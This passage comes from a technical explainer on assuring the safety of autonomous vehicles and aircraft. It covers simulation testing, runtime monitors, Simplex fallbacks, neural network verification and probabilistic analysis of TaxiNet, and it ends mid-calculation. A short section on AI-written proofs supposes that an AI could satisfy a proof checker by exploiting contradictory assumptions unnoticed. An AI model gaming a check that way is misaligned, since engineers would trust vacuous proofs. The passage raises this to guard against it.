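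Fremont and colleagues explain that Scenic discards any run that breaks a requirement set by a `require` line and draws another. This is the right way to handle scenes too close to a junction. But if an engineer also wrote the safety property as a requirement, Scenic would discard every run in which the car failed, and the remaining runs would show no failures. It is safer to save the gap at every time step using the `record` statement, described in Scenic's *Statements Reference*, and check the property afterwards.

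Every number in the program is an assumption about the world. The car ahead never aims for more than 8 m/s, so the results do not cover faster traffic. Other assumptions do not appear in the program, because Scenic's driving library supplies default values. For example, it draws car colours from popularity statistics. According to older Scenic documentation, CARLA's rain intensity affects only the colour camera. If that is still true, a simulated laser sensor would work as well in a downpour as in sunshine, although the laser sensor in the braking example of Vin and colleagues has a guarantee only when there is no rain or snow.

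### How pessimistic to be

The share of wet runs changes a car's failure rate, as in the earlier example, and it can also decide whether the car passes. Suppose that in this scenario the car satisfies its specification in 99.99% of sunny runs and 99.5% of rainy ones, and that the regulator demands 99.9% overall. Only the weights in the third line of the program change:

| Weights, sun to rain | Failure rate | Satisfaction probability |
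|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.059% | 99.94% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.255% | 99.75% |

The same car passes with the first weighting but fails with the second, because it passes only if no more than about 18% of runs are rainy. If the testers publish the rates for rainy and dry runs separately, a wetter city can apply its own weights without repeating the tests.

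NSF asked for operating environments that were "appropriately pessimistic" but did not define the phrase. One reasonable interpretation is to let the weights vary over the range consistent with the evidence and report the worst result. If weather records put the share of rainy runs between 10% and 30%, the car's figure would be 99.84%. That is lower than a forecast based on the average share, but higher than the 99.5% that results from assuming constant rain.

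A pessimistic model of the operating conditions is useful only if the conditions it describes can occur. Fremont and colleagues point out that if a program places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and some will overlap. A failure in such a scene reveals no real danger. A model can also be too optimistic, even when it gives each condition the right probability, because bad conditions tend to occur together. If 10% of real runs are wet and 10% are dark, a program that draws the two independently will make 1% of its runs both wet and dark. But if half of all wet runs are also dark because they happen on winter evenings, the true share is 5%.

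A deliberately harsh model of the operating conditions helps find failures, but the failure rate it produces does not predict the rate in use. Fremont and colleagues tested a driving program at junctions where another car always ran a red light. The program had to stay more than 5 metres from that car, and failed to do so in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% on another. If one turn in 10,000 involved such a driver, the higher rate would add only about one failure per 48,000 turns.

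### When the conditions change

Even a well-chosen distribution goes out of date as cities build new junctions, people buy new kinds of scooter, and a fleet expands to a colder region. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered their evidence and the conditions in which the system is used. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that traditional machine learning assumes a single unchanging distribution, and that its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution changes.

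Fremont and colleagues measured how time of day and weather affected a car detector they had trained on 4,000 images from a video game. At noon in sunshine, 14.3% of the boxes it drew did not match a car, compared with 27.2% at midnight in rain. The share of cars it missed rose much less, from 5.7% to 7.2%. For the braking car, a shift like this would mainly increase the risk of unnecessary braking. A safety team that counted only missed cars would overlook that increase.

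*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to weaken a guarantee, rather than discard it, when the environment changes.

1. They run the system in its original environment and build a model in which each probability is a range rather than a single number.
2. They calculate the highest failure probability, $\beta$, that is compatible with those ranges.
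3. They collect runs in the new environment and use them to calculate a Bayesian probability, $1-\gamma$, that the new environment also falls within the ranges.

With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, there is a 90% chance that the system succeeds in at least 99% of runs. In the other 10% of cases there is no guarantee, so the overall chance of success could be as low as 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is a sound way to apply a claim to a new city, but it requires data from that city. For the same reason, it can't help in the first minutes of an unexpected snowstorm, before there is enough data from the new conditions.

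### What detectors pick up and what they miss

Dario and colleagues distinguish runtime monitors by what they check. Some check that a car is still within its operational design domain. Out-of-distribution detectors check whether an input differs from the training data, either because familiar things look different (a truck in fog) or because the scene contains something new. Others look for signs that the network is failing, such as a detected car disappearing from one frame to the next.

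Whether an image is unfamiliar only roughly predicts whether a network will get it wrong, because networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly and sometimes fail on ordinary ones. Suppose a network processes 10,000 images and gets 100 of the 500 unfamiliar ones wrong, along with 95 of the 9,500 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch about half of the errors (100 of 195), and 400 of its 500 alarms would be unnecessary. Dario and colleagues add that most such detectors were designed for classifying whole images, and that few exist for the harder task of locating objects.

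In a closed loop, the problems that are hardest to detect may not look unusual. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, which they introduced while a trained program landed a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors were good at identifying corrupted observations and sudden switches in conditions, but had much more trouble with delayed observations and with changes in what the program's actions did.

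A delayed distance reading is a normal reading that is out of date. If a car is closing on an obstacle at 10 m/s, a reading that is half a second old is 5 metres too long. A car travelling at 19.8 m/s on ice is also in an ordinary state, but if it was travelling at 20 m/s and has just braked hard for a tenth of a second, it should have slowed more. To detect either problem, a monitor has to predict what each action will do. One detector that Mittag and colleagues tested samples many predictions of the next state and measures the distance from the closest prediction to the actual next state. It raises an alarm if that distance exceeds the largest one seen in normal runs.

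Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault in the same run can make the detector look better than it is, since it may be detecting only that the end of a landing differs from the beginning. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare faulty and normal runs at the same moment. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a pilot study using comparisons within single runs suggested an improvement about ten times larger than the main evaluation did. The main evaluation found no added benefit from the paper's proposed signal.

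Detectors also take time. A common method, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they reach a threshold:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k),$$

where $e_t$ is the current error, $\nu$ its normal average and $k$ an allowance for noise. Suppose the normal error in predicting the gap is 1 metre, the allowance is 0.5 metres and the error rises to 2.5 metres. Each check then adds 1 to the total. With a threshold of 4 and ten checks a second, the alarm comes after 0.4 seconds. Doubling the threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the real one to 0.8 seconds. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures both sides of this trade-off for a driving monitor, as the worst-case average delay and the mean time between false alarms.

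None of these measurements shows how well a monitor will detect a problem that nobody foresaw. Researchers test monitors by introducing faults, and they can introduce only the faults they think of. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its monitors detected the faults that researchers injected, which is evidence that the monitors worked but does not give a detection rate for unforeseen faults. Some properties also cannot be monitored at all. According to Zheng and colleagues, this may be because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or because they take too long to compute.

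### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who cannot show that a learned controller is safe can still limit what it is allowed to do. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It was first a way to try out new controllers on critical systems, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts. In a car, it works like this:

1. The learned controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee, proposes a command such as "keep accelerating".
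2. A monitor checks whether the car could still be kept safe if the command went ahead.
3. If so, the command goes through.
4. If not, control passes to a simple fallback that engineers have verified, such as full braking.
5. The learned controller gets control back only when the car is well clear of danger.

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region $R$, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Let $\Delta$ be the time from one check until a switch at the following check would take effect, and let $\text{Reach}_\Delta(x)$ be every state the system could pass through in that time, starting from $x$, whatever the learned controller does. The learned controller may stay in charge only if

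$$\text{Reach}_\Delta(x) \subseteq R.$$

A system that starts safely inside $R$ can never leave it, because at each check either the next interval is certain to stay within $R$ or the fallback takes over while recovery is still possible.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle. Its fallback brakes at 8 m/s², and in the worst case the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage. By the same calculation as for the RSS following distance, the monitor must trigger the switch to the fallback at least 31 metres from the obstacle. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, that distance would rise to 45 metres.

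Engineers rarely know $R$ exactly. If their estimate is too large, the switch comes too late, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Engineers can either work out simple switching conditions in advance, which are quick to check, or calculate the reachable states while the system runs, which takes more computing power.

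#### What engineers have to prove

The safety argument no longer requires the learned controller to be right. Engineers have to prove instead that:

- the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in $R$, under stated conditions;
- the monitor measures the state accurately enough, and works quickly enough, to switch before the system leaves $R$;
- the learned controller cannot block or delay the switch.

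If they can prove only that these things are very likely, the failure rate has two parts:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(\text{danger, no timely switch}) + P(\text{switch, fallback fails}).$$

Suppose the learned controller gets into danger in one run in 1,000, and the monitor reacts too late in one in 100 of those cases. The fallback takes over in one run in 50, mostly because of false alarms, and fails in one in 10,000 of those takeovers. The probability of a violation in a run is then at most $10^{-5} + 2 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one violation in 83,000 runs.

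The monitor's miss rate of one in 100 has to be measured on dangerous runs, not ordinary driving. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the learned controller will often be wrong at the same moment. If it misses half of the dangerous cases, the bound rises to about one in 2,000, only twice as good as having no monitor. Installing several copies of the same network does not solve the problem, because the copies tend to share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

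#### Shielding

A shield restricts individual actions and leaves the learned controller in control. If the controller commands full acceleration when only gentle acceleration would keep the car within $R$, the shield blocks or reduces the command. Zheng and colleagues suggest using shields for small, local problems and switching to the fallback when the assumptions behind the whole design fail. Shields allow smoother driving than a sudden switch to emergency braking, but some chatter, meaning they rapidly start and stop intervening.

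A shield also needs a correct model of what each action does. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that limits on actions often contain hidden assumptions about the world, and recommends that engineers state these assumptions and have the system check them continually.

### How the safeguards fail

The stopping calculation above contains such an assumption. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a monitor that switches at 31 metres works as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. Either the monitor has to recognise the wet road, or the engineers have to choose the switching distance for the worst road in the operational design domain.

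Late detection, like weak brakes, lengthens the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 8 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the cumulative sum needed. Engineers have to include this time in $\Delta$, along with the time for sensing, computing and applying the brakes. Zheng and colleagues add that a threshold chosen from test results is evidence about where the system tends to fail, not a formal guarantee, so a proof of the fallback does not cover a switch that depends on such a threshold.

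Sometimes there is no safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite positioning and may lose its radio signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land, which is demanding, and the drone could hit the mine's walls or equipment on the way. Even a fallback that seems simple needs its own hazard analysis. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead of a fast car, the car is already outside the recoverable region, and no rule for switching to a fallback can help.

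False alarms can be hazards too. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm in one check in 100,000 would raise one about every 2.8 hours. If the car braked hard each time, and one such stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end crash, the monitor would cause a crash about every 2,800 hours of driving. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that frequent false alarms may teach the people who handle them to ignore the real ones.

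A gentler first response, such as slowing down, makes each false alarm less dangerous, but it uses up time if the alarm is real. Designers can also try to prevent unnecessary switches. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design that does this by passing some information from the fallback to the learned controller, and the paper extends this cooperation to perception. If the learned part also sends information to the fallback, engineers have to show that a wrong message cannot make the fallback unsafe.

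## What mathematical proof can establish

Testing covers only the runs that engineers try, while a proof can cover every situation in a stated set, even an infinite one. A proof can therefore justify a satisfaction probability of 1 for that set. But every proof is about a mathematical object, and engineers have to decide which object to describe.

The simplest choice is the trained network by itself. A typical theorem has the form

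$$\text{for every input } x \in X,\quad N(x) \in Y,$$

where $N$ is the network, $X$ a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. For example, the network might always command braking when the gap is under 10 metres and the car is closing at more than 5 m/s. Researchers call this an open-loop property because it concerns a single pass through the network. It does not show that the car stops in time, which also depends on the brakes and on what the network commands a moment later.

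A closed-loop theorem adds equations for how the car and its surroundings move, so it can state an end-to-end requirement such as "the car never touches the vehicle ahead", but only for a model of the car.

Engineers can also prove properties of the software that runs on the machine. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites computer-checked proofs for a C compiler (CompCert) and for the core of an operating system (seL4). Such methods suit software with explicit rules. They could show that a car's computer carries out a network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the arithmetic leads to safe driving.

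### Bounding what a network can do

Most verified networks consist of simple units called ReLUs. Each one calculates a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input and two of these units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

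Suppose $x$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation pushes the range of inputs through the network one layer at a time:

1. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$.
2. Replacing negative values with zero puts $h_1$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 1]$.
3. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ in $[0, 2]$.

The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property, although the property is true. The two units can never both be positive, so $y$ never exceeds 1. The method bounds $y$ by 2 because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently.

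Branching solves the problem. If $x$ is in $[-1, 0]$, then $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is in $[0, 1]$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ is never above the line $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

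$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The lines record how each unit depends on the input, so the $x$ terms cancel. In large networks these bounds become loose too, so tools alternate between bounding and splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most successful tools in this annual contest work this way, using graphics processors.

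An exact answer can take a very long time to compute. Once the on-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a tool can rule out most patterns early. The researchers often found that after their program had split about a tenth of the ReLUs into on and off cases, the bounds determined the states of all the others.

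A verification tool can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit. No answer means only that the bounds were too loose or the time too short. It is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

### Following the closed loop

To prove something about the whole car, a tool has to calculate how the network's commands change the inputs the network receives next. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at a given time as all the states the system could then be in, starting from any permitted initial state. If no reachable state is unsafe at any time up to some limit, the system is safe for that long.

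Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 30 to 32 metres away, and a tool has proved that the network will brake at between 3 and 4 m/s² everywhere in that range. After one second at a constant braking rate, the car's speed is between 6 and 7 m/s and the obstacle is 21.5 to 24 metres away. The tool then bounds the network's output over this new set of states and repeats the calculation for the next step.

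The distance range has already grown from 2 metres to 2.5. The new set also includes some impossible states, such as a speed of 7 m/s at a distance of 24 metres. A car still moving at 7 m/s braked gently, so it covered more ground and can be at most 23.5 metres away. Over many steps, these errors can build up until the calculated set includes a collision that could never happen in the model. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the errors but takes more computation.

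Reachability calculations usually cover a limited period. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time without calculating the reachable states. It is a function $B$ of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- $B \le 0$ in every permitted initial state.
- $B > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ at the next step, whatever the model allows to happen in between.

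The system starts with $B \le 0$ and can never cross to $B > 0$, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* has an example that yields a simple barrier. A car at position $x$ with speed $v$ approaches a stop sign at position $m$ and can brake at a rate $b$. Let

$$B = v^2 - 2b(m - x).$$

When $B \le 0$, the car can still stop before the sign. Past the sign, $m - x$ is negative and $B$ is positive. While the car brakes, $B$ changes at a rate of $2v(-b) + 2bv = 0$, so it cannot rise. Accelerating does raise it. The controller may therefore accelerate at a rate $A$ for $\varepsilon$ seconds only if

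$$v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v) \le 2b(m-x).$$

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every half second, it may accelerate only if the sign is at least 17.4 metres away. A shield can enforce this rule on any learned controller, so the proof does not need to cover the network.

For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to act as the barrier and then try to verify it, because training doesn't guarantee that the barrier is valid. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six barriers valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

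### ACAS Xu

Many of these methods were first tried on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that the table was too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers built an early prototype of a replacement by training 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to imitate the table in less than 3 MB.

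Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested inputs. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the networks instead:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold when a much slower intruder is far away (lower scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
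| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 and 4. The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Proved for all |
| 7. The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
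| 8. With large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexamples to property 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers considered this acceptable, so the property was wrong. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

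The proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing in total. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

None of this shows that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of network and aircraft. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network received them, which left a finite number of inputs, and ran the network on each one. They then worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, calculating which states one second earlier could have led there, given the network's advice, and repeating the step. If a chain of states led back to a point where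 the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, the system could go from a safe start to a near-collision.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, but still could not prove the system safe. They made the rounding grid finer until they found near-collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. The generous assumptions strengthen this result, because a real system must handle these easy encounters as well as harder ones. They did prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

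An earlier paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), had a more encouraging result. It used reachability to verify two open-source systems inspired by early versions of the same family. This doesn't contradict the later result, because the networks are different.

### How large a network can be

The 2025 neural network verification competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The largest network had 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

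Network size is a poor guide to how much a proof covers, because the set of inputs matters at least as much. In one group of 100 problems, the task was to show that an image classifier gives the same answer under camera movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of these, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. On 60 image problems chosen to be difficult, the winning tool settled only 38.

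Luo and Liu (2026) used more realistic disturbances in *From Decoupled to Coupled*. Their network, with about 657,000 parameters, finds 23 points on a parked aircraft so that other software can calculate its position and orientation. They added people or vehicles to the images and tried to prove that the points stayed accurate enough for every blend of the original and altered images. With one added object that did not overlap the aircraft, they verified 99.5% of cases at a tolerance of 10 degrees in angle and 4 to 20 metres in position. At a tenth of that tolerance, they verified only 10.3%, although 88.7% passed a test on 100 random blends. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to loose bounds, though some of it may be real failures that the random test missed.

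A property reported as "proved" in the competition results may not have been mathematically proved. One tool, SobolBox, searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds satisfy it. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) puts statistical guarantees in a separate category, for cases where a mathematical proof is hard to achieve. The competition awards the same points for a statistical guarantee as for a proof.

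### Steering in conditions nobody drove

Ghalan and colleagues applied bound propagation to networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. They trained two networks for a highway and two for a main urban road in the CARLA simulator. For each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car drove at a steady 20 mph, with 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane.

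The researchers captured two images from exactly the same spot, one clear and one in fog, for example, and defined everything in between as a blend:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This reduces the problem from thousands of pixels to a single number, $s$. They divided its range into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far each piece could shift the steering. They repeated this at points along the whole route (133 on the urban road) and averaged the shifts.

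They then calculated how much steering error a car can tolerate. In a simple model of a car with wheelbase $L$ and speed $v$, a constant error of $\Delta\delta$ radians moves the car sideways by $v^2T^2\Delta\delta/2L$ in $T$ seconds. They set $T$ to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars began to leave their lane on the highway. This gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees. A network passed if its average shift could not exceed the tolerance, even when the strength of the fog varied freely from point to point.

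Excluding clear conditions, where the result is trivially true, the calculation agreed with simulated driving in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the simulated car stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the network did not pass the calculation. No constant strength of fog or darkness broke the limit, but a strength that varied along the road in the worst possible way did.

The finding that gave the paper its title is harder to interpret. For the clear-trained network on the urban road, the calculated error was within the tolerance in full-strength fog and low sun but exceeded it at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence of failures hidden between the test conditions. But the car also left its lane in every drive at full strength, where the calculated error was only 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun. A failure in 41% fog can't explain a failure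 in full fog, so the criterion must have missed something. For example, averaging over a route can hide a large error on a single bend. In one case that passed, the car used all of its 0.67 metres.

The proof is sound, and it covers a continuous range of images in a few minutes of computing. It establishes a limit on the average steering shift for blended images. To conclude that a car will stay in its lane, an engineer also has to trust the averaging, the fitted 1.85 seconds and the assumption that a half-and-half blend resembles what a camera would record in thinner fog. The researchers describe the method as a complement to simulation and plan to drive in the intermediate conditions.

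### What a proof takes for granted

Closed-loop proofs depend on a physical model, which may describe the machine poorly. One set of competition problems concerns the stability of a small drone. The problems' designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the tools had to handle only ReLUs. Two tools settled all 80 problems, but the proofs apply only to a drone that moves as the small network predicts. Applying them to the real drone would also require bounds on the difference between the network and the equations, and between the equations and the drone. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar difference for the robot arm that catches space debris, where requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

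Proofs often leave out sensing, as in Bak and Tran's analysis. One way to include a camera is to put an image generator in front of the controller. In a set of 60 competition problems about aircraft taxiing, a trained generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60. The proofs hold for images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at sunset. Another option is to describe perception errors statistically, which bases the model on measurements but gives up certainty.

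Proofs also usually treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. The same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or when software adds numbers in a different order. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system but not on another. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5, if they can show that rounding errors are smaller than the difference.

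Verification tools round numbers too, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the judges recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

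Finally, the verified network has to be the one that is deployed. Researchers often simplify networks to make them verifiable. The competition's object detector, for instance, has a much smaller core than the original. Bak and Tran's safety proof applies only to an aircraft that rounds its inputs as the proof assumes. A proof also stops applying once the network is retrained.

#### Three limiting assumptions

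*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by researchers at MIT and IBM, listed three assumptions that limited proofs about autonomous machines. Later work has relaxed them to different degrees.

- **The system already knows the relevant facts about the world, such as where the obstacles are.** This has eased in part. Ghalan and colleagues and Luo and Liu start from images, but their proofs cover only blends of particular images.
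- **Designers have a complete model of how every agent makes decisions.** For the machine's own network this has eased considerably, because tools can analyse the trained weights directly. Other drivers and pilots remain a problem. A model can allow them a range of actions, but if the range is too wide no controller is safe, and if it is too narrow the proof leaves out real behaviour.
- **Designers have an accurate model of how actions affect motion.** This has eased a little. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers recalculated reachable states during operation to account for uncertainty about its surroundings, which include ocean currents. That helps when the uncertainty has a known form, but not when the model omits an effect entirely.

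### When AI writes the proof

AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean. A small, fixed program checks every step, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or how reliable the author usually is.

AI can also write verification tools. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a tool called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect results on record. Unlike a checked proof, a "proved" answer from Vibecheck requires trust in the tool's code, but both uses of AI reduce the expert labour that verification needs.

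Making proofs easier to find matters because every software update creates a new system to verify. A carmaker is unlikely to repeat the work for monthly updates if an expert needs weeks to find a barrier certificate, but repeating it becomes realistic if an AI system can find one overnight and a checker can confirm it. It might also become practical to prove properties of the code that runs the network, in addition to properties of a model of it. Some problems will remain impractical to solve, since a true property of a large network may have no short proof.

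Making proofs easier to produce does not make their assumptions more accurate. The stop-sign proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². On a wet road they may achieve less, and the car can then pass the sign even though every step of the proof is still correct and a proof checker would still accept it.

A checker will also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, even though such a theorem applies to no possible situation. If the assumptions require a gap to be both under 5 metres and over 10, for example, any conclusion follows. An AI system asked only for a proof that passes the checker could exploit such a mistake without anyone noticing. Engineers can guard against this by asking for at least one realistic situation that satisfies all the assumptions.

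People therefore still have to read the statement of the theorem, including its definitions, even if they never read the proof. That is much less work, since the statement may take up one page and the proof thousands of lines. But they can't learn from reading whether the brakes achieve 5 m/s² in the rain, so they also have to test the brakes.

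## Carrying perception errors through to system risk

Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes on a wet road and put the figure into a proof, but a camera is much harder to include. When an aircraft is two metres to the right of a taxiway's centre line, its camera image depends on the sun, the rain, the paint on the ground and how far along the taxiway the aircraft is. Nobody has a formula for which images are possible there. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 numbers, and almost all combinations of those numbers look like static. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give the missing formula and the size of the images as the reasons closed-loop proofs are impractical for machines that steer by camera.

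One way around the problem is to train an image generator to replace the camera, as in the taxiing problems from the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies a learned model to the same task and allows for differences between images taken from the same position. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues consider it an open question whether such generators are valid substitutes for the real environment.

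Engineers can also analyze the system without modeling the images. They measure how often the network gives each wrong answer in each position, and use those error rates in place of both the camera and the network.

### TaxiNet

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the system against two properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway, and its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre. In temporal logic, the two questions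 are

$$P_{=?}\big[\mathbf{F}\,(|\text{distance}| > 8)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad P_{=?}\big[\mathbf{F}\,(|\text{heading}| > 35)\big],$$

which ask for the probability that each failure eventually happens within a given number of steps.

The researchers simplified the system by dividing the distance into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three: left, straight (within about 12 degrees) and right. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true answer, and counted its outputs. The result is a confusion matrix. For the heading, it looks like this:

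| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total turns the matrix into probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network's output is "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. A second matrix gives the probabilities for the distance. When the aircraft is in the central band, the output is "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with 0.148 and "left" with 0.010.

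These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each step of the chain has three parts:

1. The chain draws the network's two outputs at random, using the matrix rows for the aircraft's true position and heading.
2. The controller uses the outputs to choose between turning left, turning right and going straight.
3. Simple rules of motion give the aircraft's new position and heading.

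PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the total probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to one, rather than estimating it from random runs.

#### Two steps by hand

The first two steps are short enough to work out on paper. The aircraft starts in the central band, heading straight, so the correct command is to go straight.

**Step 1.** The controller turns right if the outputs are "centre" and "left", "left" and "straight", or "left" and "left" (position first, then heading). The probability of this is

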